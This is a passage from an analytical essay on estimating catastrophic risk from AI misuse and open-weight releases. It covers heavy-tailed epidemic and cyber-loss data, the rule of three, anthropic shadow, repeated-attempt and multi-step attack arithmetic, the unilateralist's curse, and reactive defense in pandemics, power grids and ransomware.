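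Corral also disputes the power law itself. A log-normal curve fits the same 72 epidemics well, and data Corral simulated from it looked just like the historical data. The estimated exponent also depends on the cut-off chosen for the start of the tail. It is 0.34 for epidemics above 33,000 deaths, 0.45 above 360,000, and over one at the highest cut-offs. The list also has gaps. It contains one epidemic between 750 and 1450 and eleven since 2008, and it omits at least ten Spanish epidemics that each killed more than 10,000 people.

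But the log-normal also predicts very large losses. Corral used it to estimate the expected final toll of an epidemic that has already killed a million people and got 109 million, a figure Corral thinks is exaggerated and presents as a mathematical exercise. The 18 epidemics in the list that killed at least a million people averaged about 21 million deaths. Corral also gives a theoretical reason to expect a power law instead. When an outbreak becomes large, people take measures against it, and these can hold the average number of new infections per case near one. In a simple model, an epidemic with an average of exactly one new infection per case has a power-law tail with an exponent of one half.

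Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, avoided the upper limit by measuring intensity, which is an epidemic's deaths divided by the world's population and by the epidemic's duration in years. Intensity has no fixed ceiling, since an epidemic that killed everyone within a month would score 12 and a faster one would score higher. They compiled 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, 182 of them with usable death tolls, and ended in 1945 so that modern vaccines and treatments would not distort the pattern. The exponent was 0.71, and one curve fitted intensities across almost four orders of magnitude.

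The curve held its shape over the centuries, but the number of epidemics starting each year varied ninefold. An epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza was a once-in-91-years event at the time, but Marani and colleagues put it at once in 400 years at the 2000–2019 rate of new epidemics. People who expect defense to keep pace can fairly count this as good news, although the interval would fall to 127 years if new diseases emerged three times as often, according to the same paper. All the epidemics used to fit the curve predate genetic engineering. They are evidence of how bad a contagious disease can get once it spreads, but not of how often someone might release one on purpose.

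### Cyber losses

Most evidence about typical AI misuse comes from computer crime, where losses are also heavy-tailed. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues, 2022) examines a commercial database of 132,126 incidents between 2008 and 2020, mostly in the United States. The loss was known for only 4,667 of them, partly because companies dislike reporting losses. Among malicious data breaches, the median loss was $0.5 million and the mean was $22 million. For the unauthorized collection of personal data, the mean was about a hundred times the median. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021), which draws on the same database, finds that in some categories the tails are so heavy that the losses have no finite mean.

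The largest events can get worse while typical ones do not. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found that the most extreme breaches were growing significantly faster than moderately large ones. The growth was clear for breaches by hackers, but not for those involving insiders, lost hardware or accidental disclosure. A measure of the typical incident would have missed most of this growth.

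The most reassuring study of extreme cyber losses is *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026). An earlier dataset has only 24 catastrophes costing over $1 billion in thirty years, too few to fit a curve to, so Henderson and colleagues looked for smaller events of the same kind, in which one cause hits several organizations at once. They used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 such events. When they ranked these by number of victims, the four known catastrophes of those years were all in the top ten. The sizes plausibly followed a power law, with events becoming five to seven times rarer for each tenfold increase in size. By extrapolation, an event a hundred times larger than the largest in the data should happen about every 206 years and cost between $100 billion and $250 billion. Henderson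 and colleagues call this catastrophic but not extraordinary by the standards of other kinds of insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) likewise concludes from past losses that insurers have priced catastrophic cyber risk fairly well, though forecasts of its cost vary widely.

If losses ten times as large are five to seven times rarer, the tail exponent is between about 0.7 and 0.85, so the expected loss again depends on where the tail ends. Past attacks may also be an unrepresentative sample. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* separates attackers who want money from attackers who want to do harm. Thieves commit most of the recorded attacks, and they prefer peripheral targets because they gain nothing by wrecking the system they steal from. An insurer who estimates the worst case from these records will therefore underestimate the damage a saboteur would do,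 however long the records get.

### How little a quiet record proves

Much of the reassurance in Tabarrok's historical series comes from things that have not happened. Simple arithmetic gives the weight of such evidence. Suppose a catastrophe has the same chance p every year, and n years pass without one. The chance of that is (1 − p)^n. A value of p is hard to reconcile with the record if it makes a quiet run this long less than 5 percent likely, so the highest plausible p solves

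(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Genetic engineering is about fifty years old, and nobody is known to have used it to start a pandemic deliberately. That record is consistent with a yearly chance of up to nearly 6 percent, which would mean a 45 percent chance of such a pandemic in the next decade. It would also be expected if the yearly chance were one in a million. Lowering the upper limit to 1 in 1,000, the yearly chance in the invented society above, would take about 3,000 years without such a pandemic.

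The rule also assumes that the chance stays constant. If publishing a capable open-weight model raises it, the years before the release are little evidence of the new chance, and the count of years without an attack has to restart at the release. After three such years, the upper limit is 63 percent a year. (This figure comes from the exact equation, because 3/n is a poor approximation when n is small.) Nobody thinks the risk is near that high, but their reasons have to come from something other than those three years.

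The record of failed attempts is one good source of such reasons. Suppose that only one attempt in a hundred would succeed, and that investigators would notice every attempt. Fifty years without an attempt would then put the upper limit on the annual rate at about 6 percent for attempts and 0.06 percent for successes. Without those assumptions, the limit for successes would be a hundred times higher. A sceptic who can support both assumptions has a much stronger case than one who points only to the absence of catastrophes. But both are hard to support for secret biological work, and a new model could raise the chance that an attempt succeeds.

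In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the Lucretius problem. They propose that one group of people write detailed stories of AI catastrophes that have never happened, and that insurance underwriters separately estimate how likely and how costly each would be. A US government terrorism insurance program already asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined car bomb that spreads radioactive material over Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues expect their method to reduce some fears too, because a vague threat can look implausible once someone spells out each step. The resulting figures are still judgments, and some critics think such probabilities are too speculative to guide policy.

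### Catastrophes that leave no observers

Some catastrophes would be missing from any record because nobody would be left to keep one. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analyzed this effect in "Anthropic Shadow" (2010). Imagine a thousand planets with civilizations like ours. Over some period each planet has a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe, and after a catastrophe there is only a 10 percent chance that anyone is around later to look back. On 500 planets nothing happens. On 50 of the others, observers remain. So 550 planets have historians, and only 50 of them, or 9 percent, find a catastrophe in their past. Historians who took this for the true rate would put it 5.5 times too low. In general, if P is the chance of the catastrophe and Q the chance that observers exist afterwards,

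underestimate = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

When Q is 1, the result is 1 and there is no bias. As Q approaches zero, the underestimate grows without limit.

The formula also shows that the shadow matters only for extinction, or for a collapse so complete that no records survive. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would leave billions of survivors, so Q would be practically 1. The absence of such pandemics from recent history is therefore evidence that they are rare, within the limits of the rule of three.

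Some critics reject the argument even for extinction, because it takes the observers' survival as given and considers only what survivors would see. Survival is more likely if catastrophes are rare, so having survived may be evidence that they are. The philosopher John Leslie's story of the firing squad supports this view. Fifty marksmen aim at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could never have observed being killed, but can still reasonably suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. By the same reasoning, a long past without extinction is ordinary evidence of low risk. Philosophers still disagree about when a person's own existence may count as evidence in this way.

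Researchers can avoid the dispute for natural dangers because some records do not depend on anyone's survival. Astronomers, for example, can estimate how often large asteroids strike by counting craters on the Moon. Nobody has a similar outside record for engineered pathogens, since no other civilization is known to have made them. But the human record of them covers only about fifty years, which limits what anyone can infer from it far more than the possible absence of observers does.

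## When a single successful attack is enough

Past attacks give only a very uncertain estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, but simple arithmetic shows how that chance grows with repeated attempts. This growth matters most for a single-success attack, which does catastrophic harm if it works once, no matter how many earlier attempts failed.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects any other. One attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, two both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. In every other case at least one succeeds:

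P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

In this simplified version of Lohn's formula, p is the chance that an attempt gets past all the layers of defense, and n counts attempts instead of layers. The table assumes that defenders stop 999 attempts in 1,000, so p is 1 in 1,000. The last column shows what they gain by halving p.

| Attempts | Expected successes | Chance of at least one | Chance if defenders halve p |
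|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 10 | over 99.9% | 99% |

The defenders' success rate is the same in every row. Phishing losses are proportional to the expected number of successful attacks, so halving p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, always halves them. When one success is enough to cause a catastrophe, halving p greatly reduces the risk if there are few attempts but barely changes it if there are thousands. To hold the chance of a catastrophe to 1 percent against 1,000 attempts, defenders can let through only about one attempt in 100,000.

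### Parity and the yearly risk

A new AI model that everyone can use may bring more attempts and also help defenders stop them. Suppose that ten groups a year attempt an attack, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The model then doubles the number of groups, while better detection halves each group's chance. The hazard rate, which is the chance per year that the catastrophe happens if it has not happened yet, does not change:

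10 × 1/10,000 = 20 × 1/20,000 = 0.1% a year

Even if defense keeps pace exactly with offense, so that the yearly chance h of a catastrophe stays constant, the risk accumulates. The chance of at least one catastrophe within T years is 1 − (1 − h)^T.

| Yearly hazard | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

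The political scientist Graham Allison's 2004 book called nuclear terrorism both inevitable and preventable, which critics thought was a contradiction. Allison (2018), in *Nuclear Terrorism*, recounts that the investor Warren Buffett defended him by pointing out that an attack is almost certain within 50 years if the annual risk is 10 percent, but that there is a 60.5 percent chance of no attack in that time if the annual risk is 1 percent.

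A constant hazard does not by itself count against releasing a model. If the hazard is the same before and after release, the accumulated risk would have existed anyway. But long-run safety requires the hazard to fall. If a 1 percent annual hazard halved every decade, the chance of a catastrophe would never exceed about 18 percent.

The size of the probability matters too. In *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, John Mueller, a political scientist who thinks the fear of nuclear terrorism is exaggerated, cites a calculation by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A yearly chance of attack of 1 in 100,000 adds up to 1 in 5,000 over twenty years, which Sunstein found uncomfortable. Mueller replies that at some point a risk becomes small enough to accept, even when the outcome would be terrible. Britain could kill millions of Americans with its submarine missiles at any time, but hardly anyone worries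 about it.

### The least protected point

Attackers can often choose where to strike, and then the defenders' average strength is a poor guide to p. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared several ways in which separate people's efforts combine into something they share, such as safety. Economists had usually added the efforts together. Under Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule, the shared level equals the smallest contribution:

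protection = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₖ)

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian gives the example of a city wall that is only as good as its lowest point. Suppose three stretches of the wall are 8 meters high and the fourth is 2 meters. If the city raises the three tall stretches to 12 meters, the average height goes from 6.5 to 9.5 meters, but attackers can still climb over the 2-meter stretch. Adding one meter to that stretch would raise the average by only 25 centimeters, but attackers would then have to climb 3 meters instead of 2.

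In Varian's analysis, nobody gains by building higher than the lowest neighbor, so the builder who gains least relative to the effort sets the height for everyone. When builders differ, adding more of them makes the wall less reliable, because the weakest member of a larger group is likely to be weaker. Similarly, a country that supervises its laboratories strictly is still exposed if a pathogen can escape from a country that does not. But Hirshleifer found that people shirk less under the weakest-link rule than when contributions are simply added together, because each person can see that shirking would lower everyone's protection. He uses this to explain why disasters bring out so much unselfishness.

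The weakest-link rule applies when attackers can choose among several ways in. When they must get through several defenses in a row, as with Lohn's layers, one excellent layer can make up for several poor ones. A vaccine that a single laboratory develops can protect people in countries with weak border checks. This is closer to Hirshleifer's best-shot rule, under which the largest contribution decides the outcome. The weakest-link rule also assumes that attackers can find the weak point. If they have to guess, strengthening any part of the defense helps somewhat.

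### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if a great many people could attempt such an attack. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, which would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

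Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Even if Szilard had kept quiet, other physicists would have made the same discovery, and no government could have banned physics or confiscated glass everywhere or completely. Bostrom thinks hundreds of people would each have destroyed at least one city.

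Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. Devastation here means the death of at least 15 percent of humanity, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. In the present arrangement, which Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", states cannot reliably stop every small group in time, and no global body can reliably settle high-stakes conflicts. Human motives also vary so much that a few people, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

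The repeated-attempts formula shows why wider access raises the risk so much, even if people become no more violent. Suppose one person in ten million would use a devastating weapon. If a thousand people can build one, the chance that at least one of them would use it is 1 in 10,000. If ten million can, the chance is 63 percent, and if a hundred million can, it is nearly certain that someone would.

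Even a difficult attack can create this danger if it does enough harm. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If such a team could instead make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, Bostrom expects that somebody would destroy civilization within a few years.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more doubtful. In a 2018 post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson wrote that he had seen no data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, poisons, germs or computers. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, a researcher who had looked for such a trend and found no strong one. Weapons became vastly more lethal up to the hydrogen bomb, but a nuclear weapon and an assault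 rifle are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. This is good evidence about technologies already invented but weaker evidence about the next one, because a black ball would break the trend. Hanson also warns that planning around extreme cases makes bad policy. Bostrom's general remedy includes real-time surveillance of the whole world, which could produce catastrophes of its own.

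### When any one of several parties can act

The same formula applies to people who mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine N parties, any one of which can take a step that affects everybody. Each wants to act only if the step would do more good than harm, but can only estimate its value, with some random error. If the step is in fact harmful, and each party has a chance p of mistakenly thinking it beneficial, the chance that somebody takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

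Suppose the true value of an action is −1 and each party's estimate of it has an independent error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single party then wrongly judges the action worthwhile 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one party does so is about 50 percent with four parties and 82 percent with ten. The average estimate may be quite accurate, but the most optimistic party determines whether the action happens. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and in 1859 one landowner, Thomas Austin, had a dozen or two brought from England for hunting. Their descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

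Publishing an AI model's weights resembles an irreversible attack when several developers hold models of similar ability, because one release is enough and nobody can undo it. But developers who rely on the same tests will tend to make the same mistakes, so each additional developer raises the chance of a harmful release by less than it would if their mistakes were independent. Where release is beneficial, additional developers only make a good outcome more likely.

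Bostrom and colleagues propose that a party in this position should hold back more than its own estimate suggests, or defer to a majority vote. In one version of their model, a lone party should act on any estimate above 0, but each of four parties should act only on an estimate above 1. They grant that history does not clearly favor such a rule. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers and revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, even though most colleagues with access would presumably have objected. The reply *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this concession its main point. Bostrom and colleagues defend the rule on the grounds that people may remember successes better than failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some rashness helped.

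### Attempts that affect one another

The repeated-attempts formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts are not. Suppose a certain kind of attack has a 1 percent chance of being feasible, in which case one attempt in ten succeeds, and a 99 percent chance of never working. The average p is 1 in 1,000, as in the first table, but the chance of a catastrophe after 1,000 attempts is 1 percent instead of 63 percent. A few dozen failures would be strong evidence that the attack does not work. Sceptics therefore have good reason to take comfort in failed plots, at least until a new model removes an obstacle that all plotters share.

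A failed attempt can also get the plotters caught. Suppose twenty groups would each try fifty times if nobody interfered, for a total of 1,000 attempts. If each failure has a 50 percent chance of getting the group caught, a group manages only two attempts on average. The total falls to about 40, and the chance of at least one success from 63 percent to about 4 percent. Allison credits the campaign against al-Qaeda with preventing thousands of people from planning and training for attacks, and notes that dozens of plots have failed or been foiled. This reduction in risk depends on the police noticing the failures, which is harder when one person works alone, and on new groups not quickly replacing the old ones.

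Very few people want mass death, and those who do may not work hard at it. Mueller cites files on a computer that al-Qaeda left in Afghanistan in 2001, which showed only $2,000 to $4,000 set aside for research on weapons of mass destruction, mostly for crude chemical work. The post *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, however, attributes the rarity and weakness of past bioterrorism mainly to technical limits, and argues that many people and groups would cause a catastrophe if they had the means.

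An AI tool that makes attacks easier would change little if past plotters lacked the will to carry them out. If they lacked the skill, the small number of past attacks is no reason to expect few once such a tool is available. These explanations are hard to separate, because people who expect to fail have little reason to try.

### Attacks that need many steps

Mueller's strongest argument is that a terrorist group has to succeed many times in a row. To build and use a nuclear bomb, it would have to obtain the material, smuggle it, recruit a skilled team, keep the whole project secret for months, and then deliver the weapon. If an attack has k steps, each with its own chance of success,

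p = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ

Mueller counts 20 obstacles. If a group had an even chance of clearing each one, its chance of clearing them all would be less than one in a million. With a one-in-three chance at each, which Mueller considers somewhat more realistic, it would be less than one in three billion.

Allison, by contrast, bet in 2004 at odds of 51 percent that terrorists would explode a nuclear bomb within ten years. Allison then gave the same odds or higher for the decade to the end of 2024. No such attack happened in either decade. If the odds were 51 percent each time, there would be a 24 percent chance of two misses in a row, so the misses weaken the forecast without refuting it.

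Mueller and Allison disagree mostly about p, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Matthew Bunn's 2006 model of nuclear terrorism, as summarized by the think tank BASIC, assumed two capable groups, each with a 30 percent chance of making an attempt in a given year, or about six attempts in a decade. If each attempt has Mueller's one in a million chance of success, the chance of an attack over the decade is about 6 in a million. To reach Allison's 51 percent, each attempt would need about an 11 percent chance of success.

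Mueller's multiplication probably gives too low a figure, because it uses the same odds for every group. If 99 groups in 100 have a 50 percent chance at each obstacle and the hundredth has a 90 percent chance, the average is still about 50 percent. But the hundredth group clears all twenty obstacles 12 percent of the time, so a group picked at random succeeds about once in 800 attempts, over a thousand times more often than Mueller's calculation implies. A group that can try each step twice also does much better, because its chance at each step rises from 50 to 75 percent. A second try isn't always possible, for example if an accomplice goes to the police.

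Also, in a long chain, a tool that slightly raises the chance of success at every step can greatly raise p, the chance that the whole attack succeeds. If the tool multiplies the chance at each of k steps by u, it multiplies p by u^k. The table shows this for 20 steps.

| Chance at each step | Chance that one attempt succeeds | At least one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1 in 3.5 billion | 1 in 3.5 million |
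| 50% | 1 in 1 million | 0.1% |
| 60% | 1 in 27,000 | 4% |
| 75% | 1 in 315 | 96% |

Raising the chance of success at each of 20 steps from 50 to 60 percent makes overall success about 38 times as likely, because 1.2 to the power of 20 is about 38. A user who noticed only a modest improvement at each step could easily miss this.

Real tools do not help equally with every step. If a model raised the chance of success by a fifth on only five of the twenty steps, p would grow by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 38. If one step, such as obtaining a rare material, kept a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, p could not exceed 1 in 1,000 even if the model made every other step certain to succeed.

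Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, applied this kind of chain to biological attacks. They assumed that a few actors, such as governments, have great resources while very many have little, and that more resources improve the odds of success at each step. When the chain is long, the most likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, because weak ones almost never finish. As the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source because there are so many more of them. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits what an actor can do. Evidence about whether an open model helps with the hardest step is therefore more useful than evidence that it is helpful in general. A model that makes that step much easier, or lets people skip it, can put an attack within reach of the largest group of potential attackers.

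## When defense starts only after the attack

Once an attack succeeds, the harm depends on how fast the damage spreads and how soon people can stop it. Societies deal with most fraud and hacking by reactive defense, which begins only after someone detects the attack. Banks refund victims, programmers repair the flaw, and a week's delay seldom changes the outcome much. But in an epidemic, cases multiply in a week, and a power grid can collapse before anyone can act.

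### Growth during a delay

While almost everyone can still catch a new disease, cases double at a steady pace:

cases(t) = c × 2^(t/d)

Here c is the number of first cases, d is the doubling time in days, and cases(t) is the total number of people infected by day t. The table uses c = 100 and leaves out saturation (the slowdown when a disease runs short of people to infect) and changes in behavior.

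| Doubling time | After 30 days | After 60 days | After 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 6,400 | 410,000 | 105 million |
| 10 days | 800 | 6,400 | 102,000 |
| 20 days | 280 | 800 | 3,200 |

A delay of 60 days is a disaster in the first row and a setback in the third. *When is vaccine prioritization worth optimizing?* (2026) makes the same point with a fuller model: if an epidemic spreads half as fast, a vaccine can take twice as long to protect people and do equally well. Even the wait between injection and protection matters, because with a five-day doubling time, cases grow about sevenfold in two weeks.

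The first row also shows that stopping the spread a month earlier can save more lives than having a better remedy later. Suppose that one infected person in a hundred dies without treatment. One response stops all spread on day 60 but offers no treatment, so about 4,100 of the 410,000 infected die. Another stops all spread on day 90 and includes a drug that prevents nine in ten deaths. By then 26 million people have been infected, and about 26,000 die despite the drug. Infections double six times in those 30 days, a 64-fold increase, so the drug would have to prevent more than 98 percent of deaths to make up for the delay.

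In a real epidemic, a month's delay often matters less than that. *Impacts of a delayed and slow-paced vaccination on cases and deaths* simulated COVID-19 vaccination in Rio de Janeiro with an earlier start and a daily pace a quarter faster than the actual one. Starting 30 days earlier at that pace would have prevented about 32,000 deaths, or 45 percent of those that followed the start of vaccination. That is far less than a 64-fold reduction, presumably because many people had already had the disease or were avoiding contact, so cases no longer doubled every few days.

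### The COVID-19 timeline

Scientists designed a COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, but people had to wait most of a year for the first doses.

| Date | Event | Days after the genome became public |
|---|---|---|
| Early December 2019 | First known patients fall ill | about 35 before |
| 31 December 2019 | The World Health Organization (WHO) learns of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan | 11 before |
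| 11 January 2020 | Chinese scientists publish the genome | 0 |
| 13 January 2020 | The American company Moderna finishes designing its vaccine | 2 |
| 16 March 2020 | The first volunteer receives it | 65 |
| 2 December 2020 | Britain authorizes the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | 326 |
| 8 December 2020 | First vaccination outside a trial | 332 |
| Late March 2021 | Half of Israelis have had a full course | about 440 |
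| End of 2021 | More than 90 countries are still below 40 percent coverage | 720 |

The date of the first vaccination is the one used in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022). The last row comes from *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues, 2024), which adds that over 40 countries had not even reached 20 percent by then. Richer countries had bought most of the early supply, and many poorer ones lacked the cold storage that the most effective vaccines needed.

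Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) point out in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* that the virus's variants spread around the world in weeks, while countermeasures took over a year to develop and distribute.

### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, proposed cutting the time between recognizing a new threat and having a vaccine to 100 days. The G7 and G20 backed the plan, which now also covers tests and treatments. By day 100, regulators should have approved an accurate rapid test and authorized a first treatment and a vaccine, and the vaccine should be ready for production at scale.

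Barnsley and colleagues modeled what this would have meant for COVID-19 if vaccination had started on 20 April 2020, 100 days after the genome became public and 232 days earlier than it did. They estimated that if countries had kept the same restrictions and vaccinated at the same pace, there would have been 8.3 million fewer deaths by the end of 2021, or about 36,000 fewer for each day saved. Removing supply shortages and improving health systems as well would have raised the number of deaths prevented to 11 million. If governments had instead used the earlier vaccines to lift restrictions sooner, it would have fallen to 5.8 million. The estimates cover 180 countries and territories but exclude China.

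The mission would not be enough by itself against a faster epidemic. In the example with a five-day doubling time, 105 million people would have caught the disease by day 100, when factories would just be ready to start. If people's caution lengthened the doubling time to ten days from day 30, the figure would be about 820,000. Weak measures that start early can therefore determine whether a strong one that comes later still has people left to protect.

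The target is also far from met. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) calls it "not yet achievable in many areas". Diagnostic tests routinely miss the target. Research funding for the mission's priority diseases other than COVID-19 fell by 29 percent in the 2024 financial year, and in August 2025 the US government ended 22 projects on mRNA, the technology behind Moderna's vaccine. The secretariat closes in March 2027. But in September, CEPI (2026) announced pledges of $240 million from Ethiopia, Norway and Britain for its next five-year plan.

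The mission faced a real test this year when, on 15 May 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the best-known Ebola virus that had no approved vaccine. Genetic sequencing later showed that the outbreak had begun about three months earlier, according to Semafor's *Ebola spread undetected for months, WHO says* (2026). *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* describes four reports of suspicious illness in the region in March and April. But health workers used tests for a different Ebola strain, which came back negative, and the symptoms resembled malaria, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Late detection is common. West Africa's Ebola epidemic began in December 2013 but was not declared until March 2014, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak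 started months before it was declared* (2026).

Developers then moved faster than ever before for Ebola. CEPI signed its first vaccine contracts within two weeks, and the first volunteers received doses 80 days after Congo reported its first case, according to Lurie and Kelland's *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (2026). (Both work for CEPI, which was seeking $128 million for the program at the time.) In the West African epidemic, the first doses took more than twice as long, although work on a vaccine had started before the outbreak. Yet on day 100 there was no approved vaccine. The first test of whether a vaccine designed for Bundibugyo prevents the disease began on 30 November, 199 days after the declaration (Epicentre, *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC*, 2026). By 2 December there were 12,550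 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths (WHO, *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026).

### When someone starts the outbreak on purpose

A deliberate release could give the disease a head start. Natural outbreaks usually begin with a few infections in one place, whereas an attacker might cause many in several places. If an epidemic doubles every five days, starting with ten times as many cases puts it about 17 days ahead. Existing tests and vaccines might not work against the pathogen, and the Bundibugyo outbreak shows how much delay that can cause even without an attacker. Health officials would also have to plan for a second release while fighting the first. If an open-weight model had helped the attackers, other groups would still have access to the same help throughout the emergency, because nobody can recall published weights.

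Some differences between deliberate and natural outbreaks favor the defenders. Police may learn of a plot before anyone carries it out, which cannot happen with a virus that jumps from a bat. Most of the response is the same whatever the cause. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat argues that tests, treatments and vaccines for all the priority diseases would protect people against natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks alike.

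### Power grids

An electricity grid can fail much faster than a disease spreads. When a transmission line fails, its power shifts at once to the remaining lines. Suppose five lines carry 80 units each and can carry at most 110. If one fails, the other four carry 100 each and the grid holds. If two fail, the other three would have to carry about 133 each, so their protective switches disconnect them too, and everything they supplied loses power. Real power flows don't divide this evenly, but real grids have similar thresholds. Operators usually plan to survive the loss of any single major component, so a large blackout generally needs several failures close together.

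In August 2003, overloaded power lines in Ohio sagged into trees while a software fault had silenced the alarms in a control room. Lines failed one after another for about an hour, and then about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power within minutes. Nobody can organize a response that quickly, so only automatic protection installed beforehand can stop such a cascade. A defense that starts afterward can only restore power.

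Restarting a dead grid is slow because most power stations need outside electricity to run their own pumps, fans and controls. In a procedure called a black start, operators begin with plants that can start alone, often hydroelectric dams or small gas turbines. They use these to power up a line to the next station and reconnect customers in small blocks. Supply and demand have to match at every moment, or the grid collapses again. Demand is also unusually high after a long outage because refrigerators and heaters all switch on at once.

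A power grid can restart quickly if its equipment is intact. Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025 and had nearly all of it back by the next morning, partly because neighboring grids were still running and could supply the first electricity. Texas has few such connections. During a winter storm in February 2021, its grid came within about five minutes of a complete collapse, and officials said a restart could have taken weeks. Operators prevented the collapse by cutting off millions of customers, but some of those cuts hit the gas facilities that supplied the power stations, which made the shortage worse.

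Physical damage can take much longer to repair. Large transformers, which raise the voltage for long-distance lines and lower it near cities, can weigh several hundred tons. Manufacturers build most of them to order, and in 2024 American buyers commonly waited two years or more for one. Utilities therefore keep spares, and the number of spares creates another threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 20 usable spares and can get five new transformers a month in an emergency. If it loses ten, it needs only to transport and install the spares. If it loses 80, it uses up the spares and waits a year for the last replacement. Utilities can restore some power sooner by rerouting and rationing it, but many people would still have unreliable power for months.

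Meanwhile other services run on reserves. Hospitals have generators but usually only a few days' fuel. Water companies need electricity to pump and treat water, and their storage tanks may last about a day. Many mobile phone masts have batteries for only a few hours, and card payments and cash machines fail without power or a network connection. These services also depend on one another. A hospital that runs low on diesel needs a supplier who can take the order, pump the fuel and get paid. The harm therefore depends on how far the outage outlasts the reserves:

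unprotected time = length of the outage − time the reserves last

A hospital with four days of diesel for its generators can get through a three-day blackout, but a two-week blackout would leave it without power for ten days unless someone delivers more fuel.

### Attacks that can wait for a response

Reactive defense can work well against ransomware. If a company copies its files every night, an attacker who locks them destroys at most a day's work. Staff disconnect the infected machines, erase them and restore the copies. Each day the company is closed costs about the same, so a recovery that takes twice as long costs about twice as much. In the epidemic example, by contrast, doubling the delay from 30 to 60 days multiplies the harm by 64.

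In 2017, malware called NotPetya, which looked like ransomware but only destroyed data, spread through the network of the shipping company Maersk. Maersk reinstalled some 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. But it had no usable backup of the records that controlled access to its whole network, and recovered them only because a power cut had taken one server in Ghana offline before the attack. Companies that test their backups and keep one copy where an intruder cannot reach it do not need such luck, but they still depend on work they did before the attack, and they cannot take back data that thieves have already stolen.

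### Why a late defense can still work

The growth formula assumes that nobody reacts, and people do react. Phone-location records from March 2020 show many Americans staying home before their state ordered it. Epidemiologists measure contagion by the reproduction number R, the average number of people whom each case infects. An epidemic shrinks once people prevent more than this share of infections:

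share to prevent = 1 − 1/R

For an R of 2.5, roughly that of the first COVID-19 strain, the share is 60 percent, which people can reach without medicine by avoiding contact. *Tweets vs Pathogen Spread* (2025) models US states and finds that an epidemic stays under control if awareness of it spreads faster than the disease and makes people much less likely to catch it.

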